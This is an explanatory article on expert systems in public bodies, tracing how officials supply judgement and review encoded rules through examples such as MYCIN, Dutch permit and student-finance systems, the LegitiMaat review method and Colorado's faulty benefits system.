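# Expert systems in public bodies: how officials supply judgement and check how encoded knowledge is applied

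## What an expert system does and where an official can intervene

An expert system is a computer program that reaches or suggests a conclusion by applying stored rules to the facts of a case. Expert systems came from artificial intelligence research in the 1960s and 1970s, when programmers tried to put the knowledge of chemists and physicians into a form that a computer could use. They suited public bodies because so much of those bodies' work already consists of applying rules. A tax office or a student grants agency handles thousands of similar files under one statute, and each file ends in a yes, a no or an amount of money. In law and administration, the term is used more loosely. Svensson (2005) explains in *Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Organizations* that it covers programs that use coded knowledge to help with a decision, including the everyday software that helps a taxpayer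 fill in a return and shows how the answers affect the bill.

The stored rules seldom settle everything. Someone has to decide whether an excuse was reasonable, or notice that the file has the wrong address. Systems differ greatly in which of these tasks the agency leaves to people and whether those people have the power to act on what they find.

### The parts of the program

The classic description of an expert system comes from work on MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) divide an expert system into two main parts. The rule base (their term is "knowledge base") holds the subject knowledge, mostly as statements of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine works out which rules apply and what follows from them. Smaller parts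 put questions to the user and explain the result.

Keeping the rules separate from the software that applies them makes them easier to change. In the first version of DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program from the group that built MYCIN, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code, and anyone who wanted to add an element had to rewrite that code. *Knowledge Engineering*, a later chapter of the MYCIN book, describes this as the start of the group's realisation that subject knowledge should be kept separate from the code. In a public body, the separation also lets a lawyer, at least in principle, check the rules against the statute without reading the software.

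An inference engine can work in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow. In backward chaining, which MYCIN mostly used, it starts from the question to be settled and works back through the rules to find which facts it needs. An official using the system notices the difference, because backward chaining produces a dialogue in which each question is asked because a rule needs the answer.

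Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) turned most of a 1981 statute on citizenship into rules and published a sample of such a dialogue in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. A user asks whether Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984, and the program prompts for his date of birth, place of birth and father's name. If the user types "why" instead of the father's name, the program prints the chain of rules that led to the question. Once it has a result, typing "how" displays the rules and facts behind it. Newer systems add a link to the law. In a Hungarian tax example from Fejes and Futó (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, a business learns that it may not register for a flat-rate tax, clicks to see that this is because it rents out property, and clicks again to read the relevant paragraph of the act.

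### One case, two answers

Take an invented benefit. A town pays a monthly supplement to residents on low incomes, and its rule base has five rules.

1. If the applicant lives in the town and the counted income is below the limit, the town pays the difference.
2. If the applicant has a partner, the counted income is both people's income and the limit is €2,000 a month.
3. If the applicant has no partner, the counted income is the applicant's own and the limit is €1,400.
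4. If another adult lives at the applicant's address, and the two share a household, that adult is the applicant's partner, unless rule 5 applies.
5. If the two are parent and child, neither is the other's partner.

Maria, who earns €900 a month, applies. The population register shows one other adult at her address, Jonas, who earns €1,600 and is not related to her. The inference engine starts from rule 1, which requires a counted income. That income depends on whether Maria has a partner, so the engine moves to rule 4. The register shows that the two live at the same address and are not related, but not whether they share a household, so the program puts that question to the caseworker. This is a judgement question, meaning a question in the system that only a person can answer.

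Suppose the caseworker visits the flat, sees two locked bedrooms and two separate shelves in the fridge, and answers no. Rule 3 applies, the program compares €900 with €1,400, and the town pays Maria €500 a month. If the caseworker instead gives more weight to the car that the two bought together and answers yes, Rule 2 applies. Their joint income of €2,500 is above the €2,000 limit, so Maria gets nothing. All the other inputs are identical and the inference engine works correctly both times, so checking the arithmetic would find no error in either result.

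The explanation function will not help much here either. It can show that rule 4 applied because the caseworker answered "yes" to the household question, but not why the caseworker gave that answer. Only the caseworker knows the reasons, unless they wrote them down.

If nobody answers, what happens next depends on a technical choice that few caseworkers ever see. In the kind of logic that Sergot and colleagues used, a "not" holds whenever every attempt to prove the opposite fails, a convention that programmers call negation as failure. A blank answer would then leave the program without proof of a partner, so rule 3 would apply and the town would pay. Sergot and colleagues consider the convention safe only where it is reasonable to treat everything unknown as false. A more cautious designer would make the program stop until someone answers.

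### How the rules get in

Knowledge transfer is the work of turning law, policy and staff expertise into rules that a program can apply. Statutes are the easiest source because they are already written down. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Nationality Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. Builders of other expert systems first have to get the knowledge from an expert, but Sergot and colleagues found that problem "almost entirely absent" in legislation.

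The translation still went by trial and error. The first rule for citizenship by birth concluded only that a person is a British citizen. The team then found that a later subsection depended on which provision had made the person a citizen, so they rewrote the rule to record the provision and the date. Another section makes a child legitimate if the parents marry afterwards, so the team had to change "parent" to "parent on a given date" in every rule that used the word. By the time there were hundreds of rules, it was, in the group's words, "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy or required a major rebuild.

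A statute covers only part of what staff do. Agencies add policy manuals, and experienced caseworkers use methods that appear in neither the statute nor the manuals. To capture this kind of knowledge, the MYCIN group relied on a knowledge engineer, who interviews the expert and writes the rules. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter of the book, describes how the engineers pressed physicians to justify their questions and decisions, extracted single facts from the answers, and gave the resulting rules back to the physicians to criticise.

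After that the work followed a loop described in *Knowledge Engineering*. The expert proposes a rule and the engineer enters it. The engineer reruns old cases to check whether any results have got worse, and takes any problems back to the expert. The expert then tries new cases until something goes wrong, and the two start again. According to the chapter, communication problems are inevitable because the engineer by definition understands the subject far less well than the expert does.

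The group had also assumed that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the other rules or at how the inference engine would use it. It had to correct both assumptions. Some experts did better when they could see similar rules, and sometimes an expert had to understand how a rule would affect the overall result before writing it. The same presumably applies to a lawyer in a public agency who approves rules one at a time. Each rule may be a fair reading of its section, but together the rules may still produce a result that nobody intended.

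This kind of checking is much easier with traceability, which means that each rule in the system is linked to the section of law or policy it comes from. In the software that Fejes and Futó describe, the builders attach paragraphs of the law to individual rules. When there is a new version of the law, the program lists the rules that someone may have to change.

Systems that learn from data skip most of this. In machine learning, a program adjusts a mathematical model to fit many examples, often past cases with known outcomes, and nobody writes the rule. Fejes and Futó conclude that such systems cannot make administrative decisions on their own, only help prepare them. Hungarian law requires a decision to contain the facts, evidence, reasons and legal provisions, but a learned model doesn't show how it gets from inputs to outputs.

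Some learned models can be inspected, and written rules may be hard to follow or unfair. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish "glass-box" systems from "black-box" ones. They also point out that thousands of hand-written rules can interact in ways a person can't follow. Even a rule that anyone can read may work unfairly. Their example is a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which could catch women on maternity leave.

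### What stays outside the rules

"Share a household" is a vague term, and statutes contain many like it. The Nationality Act refers to "good character", "reasonable excuse" and sufficient knowledge of English without defining them. Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest solution. Their program assumes that the vague condition holds and includes it in the answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They mention a more ambitious method of studying earlier cases and adding rules of thumb that replace the vague term with concrete facts. Maria's town might adopt the rule of thumb that a joint bank account means a shared household. That would probably be right most of the time, but the caseworker would have to watch for exceptions.

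Discretion is a legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances. Maria's caseworker has to judge whether a legal condition holds, and once that is settled the town has no choice about paying. An official with discretion can know all the facts and still have a choice to make. For example, one clause of the Nationality Act lets the Secretary of State treat a period of twelve months as if it were six years, if the special circumstances of a case seem to justify it. Sergot and colleagues wrote this as two rules, one for the standard case and one that applies only if the Secretary of State decides that it should. These rules are enough to work out who is a citizen, but they don't help the Secretary of State decide. The parts of the act that the team left untranslated included other discretionary decisions.

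Some cases involve facts that the drafters of a law did not foresee. Under the act, a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as a citizen unless someone shows that the conditions for citizenship were not met. Suppose the parents turn up years later and neither of them was British or settled in the country. Logically, the conclusion that the baby was a citizen must be withdrawn. But the act has no provision for withdrawing it, and the drafters do not seem to have considered the possibility. Unless a person reviews such a case, the outcome will be whatever default the programmer chose.

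Experienced staff cannot put into words some of what they do. A caseworker may sense that an application is odd well before being able to say why. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* cites evidence that when experienced clinicians teach, they can recall only about 30% of the decisions and strategies that have become automatic for them, and may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* also holds that asking people is not enough to draw out their practical know-how. Both papers recommend cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for studying how skilled people work that typically combines detailed interviews with observation and the study of documents. The 30% figure may not hold for benefits staff, but a rule base that rests on interviews alone very likely lacks part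 of what the staff actually do, and they would be poorly placed to notice what is missing.

### Deciding, recommending, guiding

A public body can let an expert system decide cases, have it recommend a result, or use it to guide an official through the law. Research cited by Rystrøm and colleagues similarly distinguishes between systems that supersede, offload or suggest a human judgement.

Where the system decides, the agency issues its result as the decision, and a person sees the file only if something diverts it. This is already routine for simple benefits and taxes. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. Civil servants handled files with a fraud flag and files that had both an international element and too little data. Computers also settled about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed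 each year. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens regard these programs as closer to administrative calculators than to expert systems in the strict sense, though the programs also apply stored rules to the facts of a case.

Some expert systems recommend a result, which the official can accept or reject. Others guide the official through the legal questions in order and provide the relevant provisions, and the official's answers lead to the conclusion.

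Fejes and Futó say that an expert system may replace the administrator entirely where the statute leaves no discretion, but may only advise where it leaves some. This is a sensible starting point, but it does not account for Maria's benefit, where the town has no discretion and the program still cannot finish without a human judgement.

A system's official label can also mislead. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) write in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that by the early 1980s, Dutch student grants officers formally assessed every application themselves, but in practice "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. A recommendation that nobody ever rejects is hard to tell apart from a decision. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, makes officials less likely to reject recommendations.

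### Four points of control

An official can intervene at four points: the rules, the inputs, the result in a single case, and later review. Each catches mistakes that the others tend to miss.

Lawyers and experienced staff check the rules mostly before anyone applies, by reading the rule base against the law and running old cases through it. A mistake at this stage affects everyone the rule applies to. If someone typed €1,040 instead of €1,400 in rule 3, Maria would get €140 a month instead of the €500 the law gives her, and every other applicant without a partner would also get too little. A caseworker who sees one plausible-looking file at a time might not notice the error for years.

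An official controls the inputs by checking the facts and answering the judgement questions. If Jonas moved out in March and the register still has him at the address, the system will give a wrong result even if its rules are perfect. Only someone who talks to Maria or reads her letter is likely to discover the error.

An official can then check the result in an individual case against the person's circumstances before it goes out. An override is the power to replace the system's result with a different one. Escalation means sending the case to another person or unit instead of changing the result. Who may override or escalate depends as much on the law as on the software, because the power to decide often belongs to a delegate, an official to whom the law or a superior has given it.

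Staff who cannot override a result can still change it by changing the inputs. Zouridis and colleagues write that once forms and screens had replaced open assessment, officials were left with "the manipulation of the information to achieve the desired outcome". A caseworker in Maria's town who thinks rule 2 is harsh can answer "no" to the household question. Maria then gets her money, but her file contains a false statement, and the people responsible for the rules never learn that the caseworker objected to rule 2.

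Later review includes objections, court appeals and audits. It depends on the audit trail, a record of the inputs, rules, human answers and reasons behind a decision. In Maria's case, the trail has to include what the caseworker saw in the flat. If it recorded only a "yes", the appeal officer would have to repeat the visit, perhaps after Jonas has left.

### Where the discretion goes

Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system. They start from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's account of street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with citizens and whose daily choices together become the policy.

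The old Dutch student grants office fitted that account well. Officers knew many of the students, sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing, and had great freedom to decide who got what. They used that freedom in ways that now look strange. A girl could receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for university without help.

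Computers came into use from the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step of a process requires standard input from the step before, so the assessment became more and more formal. A new act in 1986 specified the assessment in elaborate detail, and staff who typed in forms replaced the officers who had assessed them. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, the system handles routine cases without human involvement. The remaining staff build and maintain the systems, manage production, or deal with questions and objections.

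Officials also lost their discretion over traffic fines, and more quickly. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Designers still have to decide what words mean. They choose the definitions, settle the vague terms and link one database to another. In the student finance system, they interpreted the provisions on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court rejected. A designer in Maria's town could do something similar by deleting the household question and having the program treat any unrelated adult at the same address as a partner. Maria would lose her €500 without any caseworker having judged her situation,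 and other people who share a flat to save on rent might lose money in the same way. The designer would have made a single judgement for all of them, probably in a meeting about the software.

Bovens and Zouridis see real gains in the change, because a program's decisions are not swayed by incidental observations, such as whether an applicant came by car. But they worry that parliament and the public have little control over the designers, and that rules without exceptions can produce a new kind of arbitrariness, which they call digital rigidity. To address the first problem, they propose parliamentary review of the systems and public access to the decision trees. For the second, they propose hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when the result would be plainly unjust, and a guarantee that a member of staff will look at an individual's situation on request.

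The argument has limits, some set by its own authors. It rests mainly on two Dutch cases, concerns large agencies that process cases in bulk, and works best where the law already has an if-then form. Later research has also found that front-line staff keep more discretion than the word "system-level" suggests. In their 2020 update, Zouridis and colleagues cite a study of inspectors who acted strategically to protect their freedom, and another, by Jorna and Wagenaar, which concluded that discretion at the operational level had become hidden rather than moved. They accept that in complex fields professionals can still steer the outcome through what they enter. The 2002 thesis therefore describes a child benefit claim with complete data very well, but it describes a case like Maria's only as long as the designers take the question away from the caseworker.

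The update adds that designers may lose sight of the rules as well, a difficulty missing from the original argument. The Dutch child benefit and income tax systems had grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Someone has to decide early on to have a clean rule base that a lawyer can read, and then maintain it. Correcting a single decision was also awkward. When an official withdrew a decision stored as a code, it was sometimes impossible to delete the code, and the only technical remedy was to add a note that it was wrong. Other agencies use the same data for their own decisions.

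## Dutch permits and student finance: reviewing the encoded knowledge itself

A rule base is easiest to examine while people are still writing it. By 1992 the Dutch public works agency, Rijkswaterstaat, had an expert system for water permits in full operation. *AI-Tools, Politics and Legal Theory* (Schmidt and van Besouw, 1992) describes how the knowledge got into the system and what the builders left out. Van Besouw worked at the informatics centre that built the system with the agency.

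### Sorting the permits first

Under the Dutch Water Pollution Act, a business needs a licence to discharge waste water into open water. Technical experts granted most of these licences, mainly by following earlier ones for similar processes and substances, and some of the licences were legally wrong. The agency's lawyers did not have time to check them all, and spending limits prevented the agency from hiring more lawyers. The regional offices had also come to grant licences in different ways.

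The agency decided to keep its lawyers for difficult applications and use JES (Juridisch Expert Systeem) for simple ones. Lawyers sorted the applications because there was no standard test for separating simple cases from difficult ones. For a simple application, the user entered the relevant data in JES by answering the same questions as on the application form. The system's rules covered both procedure and technology, and their most important conclusion was whether the agency could grant a licence. A separate program then selected the matching passages of text and assembled them into a draft licence. An official could edit the draft in a word processor or print and sign it unchanged.

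The rules came from the agency's own lawyers and technical staff. The developers began with one part of the act, so that users could see results early, and added harder parts later. As in the MYCIN project, the experts and developers had trouble communicating. The developers also found that the licensing process often left out considerations that belonged in it, because the lawyers and technical staff had misunderstood each other. Some relevant rules known to one group were "totally unknown to the other". A lawyer reviewing only the legal rules, or a technical expert reviewing only the technical ones, would not have noticed the gap.

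The act also contained exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions. Encoding them all would have taken a lot of work and might have made the system unworkable, so the builders left out those that, according to their experts, hardly ever occurred. If a car wash covered by one of these rare exceptions applies for a licence, JES has no rule for the exception and will draft an ordinary licence. The only safeguard is that the lawyer sorting the application has to spot the exception at the start. Schmidt and van Besouw say that lawyers should recognise all such cases at that stage, but they give no figures on how often the lawyers did.

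Some questions could not be settled by looking at a single application. The act requires the agency to weigh a discharge against the quality of the receiving water, so the first ten companies on a canal might get a licence while the eleventh is refused because the water can take no more discharge. Even if all eleven decisions were correct, the agency would still have to consider whether the result was fair to competitors. The government had also adopted "sustainable development" as a policy, but JES could not apply it because nobody had yet written practical guidelines.

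JES relied on its experts having real expertise to pass on. Schmidt and van Besouw are more doubtful about this in their second case, a planned system to help Dutch judges compare sentences. They warn against assuming that judges already share a body of professional knowledge about sentencing. An earlier project assumed this, and they say the approach tends to produce a model of one judge's personal expertise that other judges will not accept.

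### Testing what officials know

Seven years earlier, Bruinsma and Braam (1985), in *Analyse van besluitvormingsprocessen bij de overheid*, had raised a similar doubt about civil servants. They expected personal views, prejudice and the influence of colleagues to colour what officials told the builders of an expert system. If the builders turned these statements into rules, the prejudice would look like policy. Asking the officials more questions would not solve the problem, because they might not know what influenced them or might not want to say. Bruinsma and Braam therefore proposed checking what officials say against their actual decisions before encoding it.

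Their procedure has six steps.

1. List the considerations that may be influencing the decisions. Include the official policy aims and any improper considerations that earlier research has found.
2. For each consideration, choose an observable feature of the applicants that would indicate it.
3. Collect the features and the outcomes independently of the officials, by going to the applicants.
4. In one half of the decisions, check whether the outcome varies with each feature. Where it does, write the link as an if-then rule.
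5. Use the rule to predict the decisions in the other half, and score the predictions.
6. Take the results back to the officials and correct the knowledge before it goes into the system.

Bruinsma and Braam tried the first five steps on 91 requests that 28 public primary schools in one city made between 1972 and 1975. The schools wanted money for teaching materials such as reading books, which they had no automatic right to. Bruinsma and Braam tested three considerations. The first was equality, since the city's official policy was to give children from different social backgrounds equal chances. They measured it by the share of parents in low-status jobs. The second was keeping children from ending up in an exceptional position, which they assumed the city wanted and measured by the number of pupils referred to special education. The third was the school's prestige, which should not have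 counted. They measured it by growth in the number of pupils.

In the first half of the data, the city had granted 34 of 46 requests for money, or 74%. It had granted 21 of 26 requests from schools with many parents in low-status jobs, and 13 of 20 from the other schools. This gave the rule "if the share of low-status jobs is high, grant the request; otherwise refuse". The other two features produced similar rules.

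Bruinsma and Braam scored the rules with an index from weather forecasting. The index is the share of granted requests that the rule predicted correctly, plus the share of refused requests that it predicted correctly, minus one. Scores range from −1 for a rule that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect rule. A rule that always predicts "grant" would be right 74% of the time in this city, but it scores 0 because it misses every refusal. The rule about parents' jobs scored 21/34 + 7/12 − 1 = 0.20 in the first half and 22/35 + 4/10 − 1 = 0.03 in the second.

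| Consideration | Indicator | Score, first half (46 decisions) | Score, second half (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Parents in low-status jobs | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Avoiding an exceptional position | Referrals to special education | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Prestige | Growth in pupils | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Bruinsma and Braam treated a consideration as influencing decisions if its rule predicted the second half about as well as it fitted the first. By that standard, the city was wrongly ignoring its own equality policy and wrongly responding to prestige. When they combined the rules on parents' jobs and referrals, the score fell less between the two halves, from 0.25 to 0.20, so equality may have played some part.

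The finding about prestige is weak. The second half contained only ten refusals, so moving one to the other side of the rule would have changed the score by 0.10, more than the whole score for prestige. The standard is also odd, because a useless rule that scored 0 in both halves would pass it. And a growing school may get money for books simply because it has more children who need them. Bruinsma and Braam did not test for statistical significance, and they warned against firm conclusions from so few cases. They mainly wanted to know whether the procedure could be carried out.

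The procedure's great advantage is that it uses independent data. An interview would be unlikely to have revealed that officials favoured prestigious schools. But the procedure can only find considerations that someone thought to test, and it needs a good indicator for each.

### Common sense as a risk score

DUO, the agency that runs Dutch student finance, had a problem close to the one Bruinsma and Braam feared. Students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant, and DUO checks whether those who claim it really live away from home. Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces* reports that between 2010 and 2023 the agency used a simple risk profile with three criteria to decide where to send its inspectors.

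The profile gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. DataGuidance, a service that follows privacy law, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that these factors were based on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification. Students with higher scores were more likely to be checked and to be visited at home by an inspector.

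None of the three criteria concerns where a student's family comes from. But *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) reports Statistics Netherlands figures showing that students of non-European descent received more visits than others, even where the risk of fraud was low. This suggests that the score alone did not explain the difference. The cabinet apologised for "indirect discrimination", and the education minister decided that DUO should revise all its decisions from these checks. DUO's annual report for 2024 describes this as a complicated process that will take years.

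A lawyer who read the profile line by line might well have found it reasonable, since a student who rents a room two streets from home looks a little suspicious. Someone had to compare the students DUO visited with those it did not to see the harm. This comparison is essentially Bruinsma and Braam's test, with descent as the improper consideration.

### Opening DUO's rules to outsiders

The risk profile only selected students for checks. The rules that decide who gets a grant, and how much, affect far more people, and no caseworker handles most of these decisions. Lokin's *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026* (2026) names DUO among the large agencies whose systems make huge numbers of decisions fully automatically, including the calculations and the checks on conditions. In such an agency, reviewing the rules replaces much of the checking that officials once did file by file.

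Outsiders could rarely review the encoded rules themselves. In her dissertation on automated decisions, the legal scholar Marlies van Eck found that agencies often did not have their decision rules in a form that anyone could assess (reported in Timmer and Rietveld, *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, 2019). DUO then offered to make all its rules available for research. According to van Eck's slides, *Experiment in The Netherlands*, the project began "4 yrs and 2 major scandals later", with funding from the interior ministry. The group, whose scientific advisers included Bovens and Zouridis, gave itself five months to work out a method.

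The result was a method called LegitiMaat, which *LegitiMaat 1.0.3* (van Eck, Lokin and colleagues, 2022) sets out in full. The method brings together three kinds of reviewer. A lawyer checks whether the automated decisions comply with the law, the principles of good administration and the ban on discrimination. A software developer from another agency assesses the quality of the design, and an auditor checks whether the agency is spending public money lawfully.

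The review begins with a self-evaluation. About six weeks before the visit, the agency starts collecting the text of the law, the decision rules, the functional design, screenshots, standard letters, work instructions and an overview of citizens' phone calls and complaints. It also answers a questionnaire for each of the three perspectives. Since nobody can review everything, van Eck and colleagues recommend choosing two extremes: an easy decision, such as establishing someone's age, and a hard one that depends on the facts and circumstances.

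Many of the legal questions concern points where meaning can get lost. Do two analysts who interpret the same section reach the same result? If DUO interprets a term from the nationality act, does it check that meaning with the immigration service? Does the agency record when an employee may overrule the system? Do programmers who find a gap go back to the policy staff, or fill it themselves in the code?

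In the developer's part, the agency writes scenarios, links each scenario to a set of rules, and links each set of rules to test cases. In van Eck and colleagues' example, scenarios A to D each lead to a set of rules with test cases, but scenario E leads to no rules, so nobody has tested it. A reviewer who read only the existing rules could easily miss this gap, because there might be nothing wrong with any of them.

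Four or five reviewers then visit the agency with an independent chair and secretary. They interview staff, study court cases and examine a sample of real decisions. Van Eck and colleagues compare this to a driving test. An examiner can see a learner look in the mirror, but can't tell from that alone whether the learner has noticed the cyclist. Similarly, an agency may have an exemplary procedure for writing rules and still send out unlawful decisions. After the visit, the team writes a report and the agency draws up a plan to carry out the recommendations. Ideally, a team repeats the review every three years.

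The project mostly showed how hard it is to review rules. *Experiment in The Netherlands* lists no errors in DUO's grant rules, but it reports that the public bodies found it almost impossible to locate the necessary documents, and that even experts could not actively study automated decisions in the time they had. Members of the group had trouble understanding each other and the way the agencies were organised. They also found the rules too difficult to understand without first learning how the people who made them worked together, so they switched to having staff show and explain the process.

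These findings are useful, but they do not show how many mistakes a LegitiMaat review would catch. An agency's own assurance does not show this either. The education ministry states in the questionnaire *Zicht op algoritmes* that DUO converts its schemes into rules consistently, but an outsider can only test this by comparing the rules with the law. The only further use listed in the slides is a planned trial on social insurance legislation.

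The method covers rules that people have written, not models that learn from data, so it can't assess a statistical method for selecting files. It also can't be used if a supplier refuses to hand over the documentation, although the agency is still responsible for interpreting the law correctly.

### From statute to code

Errors often arise before a programmer writes any code. Timmer and Rietveld summarise a study of the Dutch tax and immigration authorities in which Lokin found that the models behind the rules were often not based on a direct analysis of the legislation. The people drafting the laws had little or no contact with the system designers.

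In 2024 it emerged that UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, had long been making mistakes in deciding who qualified for disability benefits and how much they should get. The Netherlands Court of Audit investigated, and Lokin reports that it found that legal rules had been built into the software wrongly and that nobody had updated the system when the law changed. Lokin also points out that UWV's quality management showed no sign of regular cooperation between caseworkers, lawyers and IT staff on translating the law into software, or of a process for validating their choices. A joint review would have had a good chance of catching these mistakes, because anyone comparing the rules with the current statute could have seen the difference.

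The Dutch tax authority has a method that makes such a comparison routine. Its staff analyse a new law in a structured way, document every interpretation, mark where someone still has to exercise discretion, and test the rules on concrete situations before the system goes live. A typical annual tax plan contains about fifty measures, so they also need to know exactly which parts of the software each one affects. Lokin's main criticism is that the analysts start too late, only after the lower house has passed the bill, when they can no longer ask parliament to repair an unclear definition.

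A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, could write a first draft of these rules from the statute. Lokin opposes using generative AI to settle a person's legal position, because she thinks a benefit or fine should follow from rules based in law and specific data about that person, not from probabilities calculated from other people's data. Her objection is weaker against a model that only drafts rules, since people could read and correct the draft before any applications came in.

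The draft would need the same checks as one written by a person. A second analyst could interpret the section without seeing the draft, and caseworkers could test the draft on their scenarios. The exceptions would need particular care, because a missing one is hard to notice in a text that otherwise reads well. Automation bias could affect this work too, since a lawyer with two hundred neatly written rules to approve might start approving them without checking them properly.

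### What a reviewer can miss

Where the law is precise, encoded rules can be very reliable. *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006) examined an expert system for housing assistance that processed 75% of applications without human involvement. Groothuis drew 200 decisions at random from the 1,031,000 that the planning ministry had made on first applications in one year, and checked each file against the housing act and general administrative law. She found no errors in the content of the decisions. The rules for calculating the benefit were complicated, but they left no room for judgement, and the program applied them consistently.

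Groothuis found 16 decisions with inadequate reasons. The system assembled its letters from standard blocks of text, and some blocks left out steps in the reasoning, so the explanation made no sense to the recipient. In three other cases, the program had not verified data as the law required. A reviewer who looked only at the calculation rules would have missed all 19 problems. LegitiMaat is better suited to finding such problems because its reviewers also collect the letters and check whether the stated reasons are correct.

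A sample without errors is weaker evidence about rare cases. If 1.5% of the decisions had been wrong in content, a random sample of 200 would still have contained no errors about one time in twenty. Over a year, that rate would have meant more than 15,000 wrong decisions. If the mistakes were concentrated among people in some unusual situation, looking for those people would have worked better than drawing more files at random. Complaints and court cases are a good place to start, though they only include people who had the energy to object.

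Some unusual cases are caused by a wrong entry in a register, such as an out-of-date address for Jonas in Maria's case, and not by a faulty rule. Lokin describes a tenant who learns that his rent allowance is zero because someone else is registered at his address. He didn't know, because the main occupant gets no notice when another person registers there. The population register belongs to a different part of government, so the tenant has to persuade his municipality that the other resident does not exist, which is hard to prove. Even if he succeeds, the correction is not retroactive, so his allowance for the earlier period stays at zero.

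LegitiMaat asks which other agencies receive a decision and whether they also receive later corrections. A reviewer could therefore discover that people like this tenant have nowhere to turn for help, even without finding a bad rule. In PONT Data&Privacy's interview *Marlies van Eck* (2021), van Eck argues that every automated decision system should have a "Kafka button", presumably a way for someone in this situation to get out of the automated process. The law already gives the tenant a partial way out, because both the act on the population register and the act on rent allowances leave agencies some room to depart from the registered address. But Lokin observes that agencies often stick strictly to the register.

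## Colorado benefits and Arkansas home care: wrong rules that staff could not correct

County offices in Colorado decide who receives Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash welfare. In September 2004 the state moved all 64 counties to a single expert system, the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS). The legal scholar Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into CBMS by April 2007. Caseworkers knew about many of the resulting errors but could not change the rules.

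### How Colorado's policy became code

State programmers wrote the rule base for the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which Colorado called decision tables, and the contractor EDS built the inference engine. A caseworker typed in the facts, CBMS proposed a decision and an amount, and the caseworker reviewed and finalised the result, so formally a person decided every case. The state piloted the system in a few counties for only twenty days before introducing it statewide, and EDS had not tested whether the rules matched the policy behind them.

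Citron gives several reasons why policy changes when programmers turn it into code. Few programmers know benefits law, and a 2005 review of CBMS by the consultancy Deloitte attributed some of the wrong rules to programmers misreading policy. Programmers may also prefer yes-or-no questions because these are easy to code. Food stamp law, for example, limits unemployed adults without children to three months of help, but it has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions, and those to others. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The builders of the Dutch permit system also left out exceptions, but a lawyer sorted the applications first.

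Some of the Colorado errors are easy to see next to the law.

| Rule in CBMS | The law | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse Medicaid to pregnant women who are "not in an approved facility" | Federal rules set no such condition | February 2005 |
| Give food stamps to college students whatever hours they work | Federal law required them to work twenty hours a week | July 2005 |
| Stop food stamps for people with past drug problems | Under Colorado law, a drug conviction did not count unless the court had found misuse of food stamps | February 2007 |
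| Apply income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | Neither federal nor state law authorised these limits | March 2007 |

Citron took these errors from the release notes that the state issued with each round of corrections. Her count therefore leaves out any wrong rule that nobody had found. It may also include errors that had little to do with interpreting the law, since the notes cover problems such as sending a client the wrong letter.

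About 2.9% of food stamp decisions were wrong before CBMS, but 7.4% were wrong in 2005, compared with 5.5% nationally. In a sample of files, state auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications and 41% of the Medicaid cases. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Some errors also cost the state money because they led to overpayments. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that Colorado repaid the federal agriculture department $9.4 million in 2008 for food stamp errors.

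### Six thousand pages of workarounds

Caseworkers could spot at least the obvious errors, such as a refusal of benefits to a pregnant woman, without reading any code. But only the programmers who maintained the decision tables could change a rule, and they often took a long time. A Denver newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and the correction came almost two years later. Citron doesn't explain the delay in detail, but with hundreds of defects to fix, some presumably had to wait.

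In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result. This was official practice, and the state published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The false entries were often the only way to follow the law, whereas Dutch officials had quietly changed inputs to avoid legally correct rules and reach the outcome they wanted. Colorado's workarounds may have helped the client at the time, but they also left false information in the file for the next caseworker to rely on.

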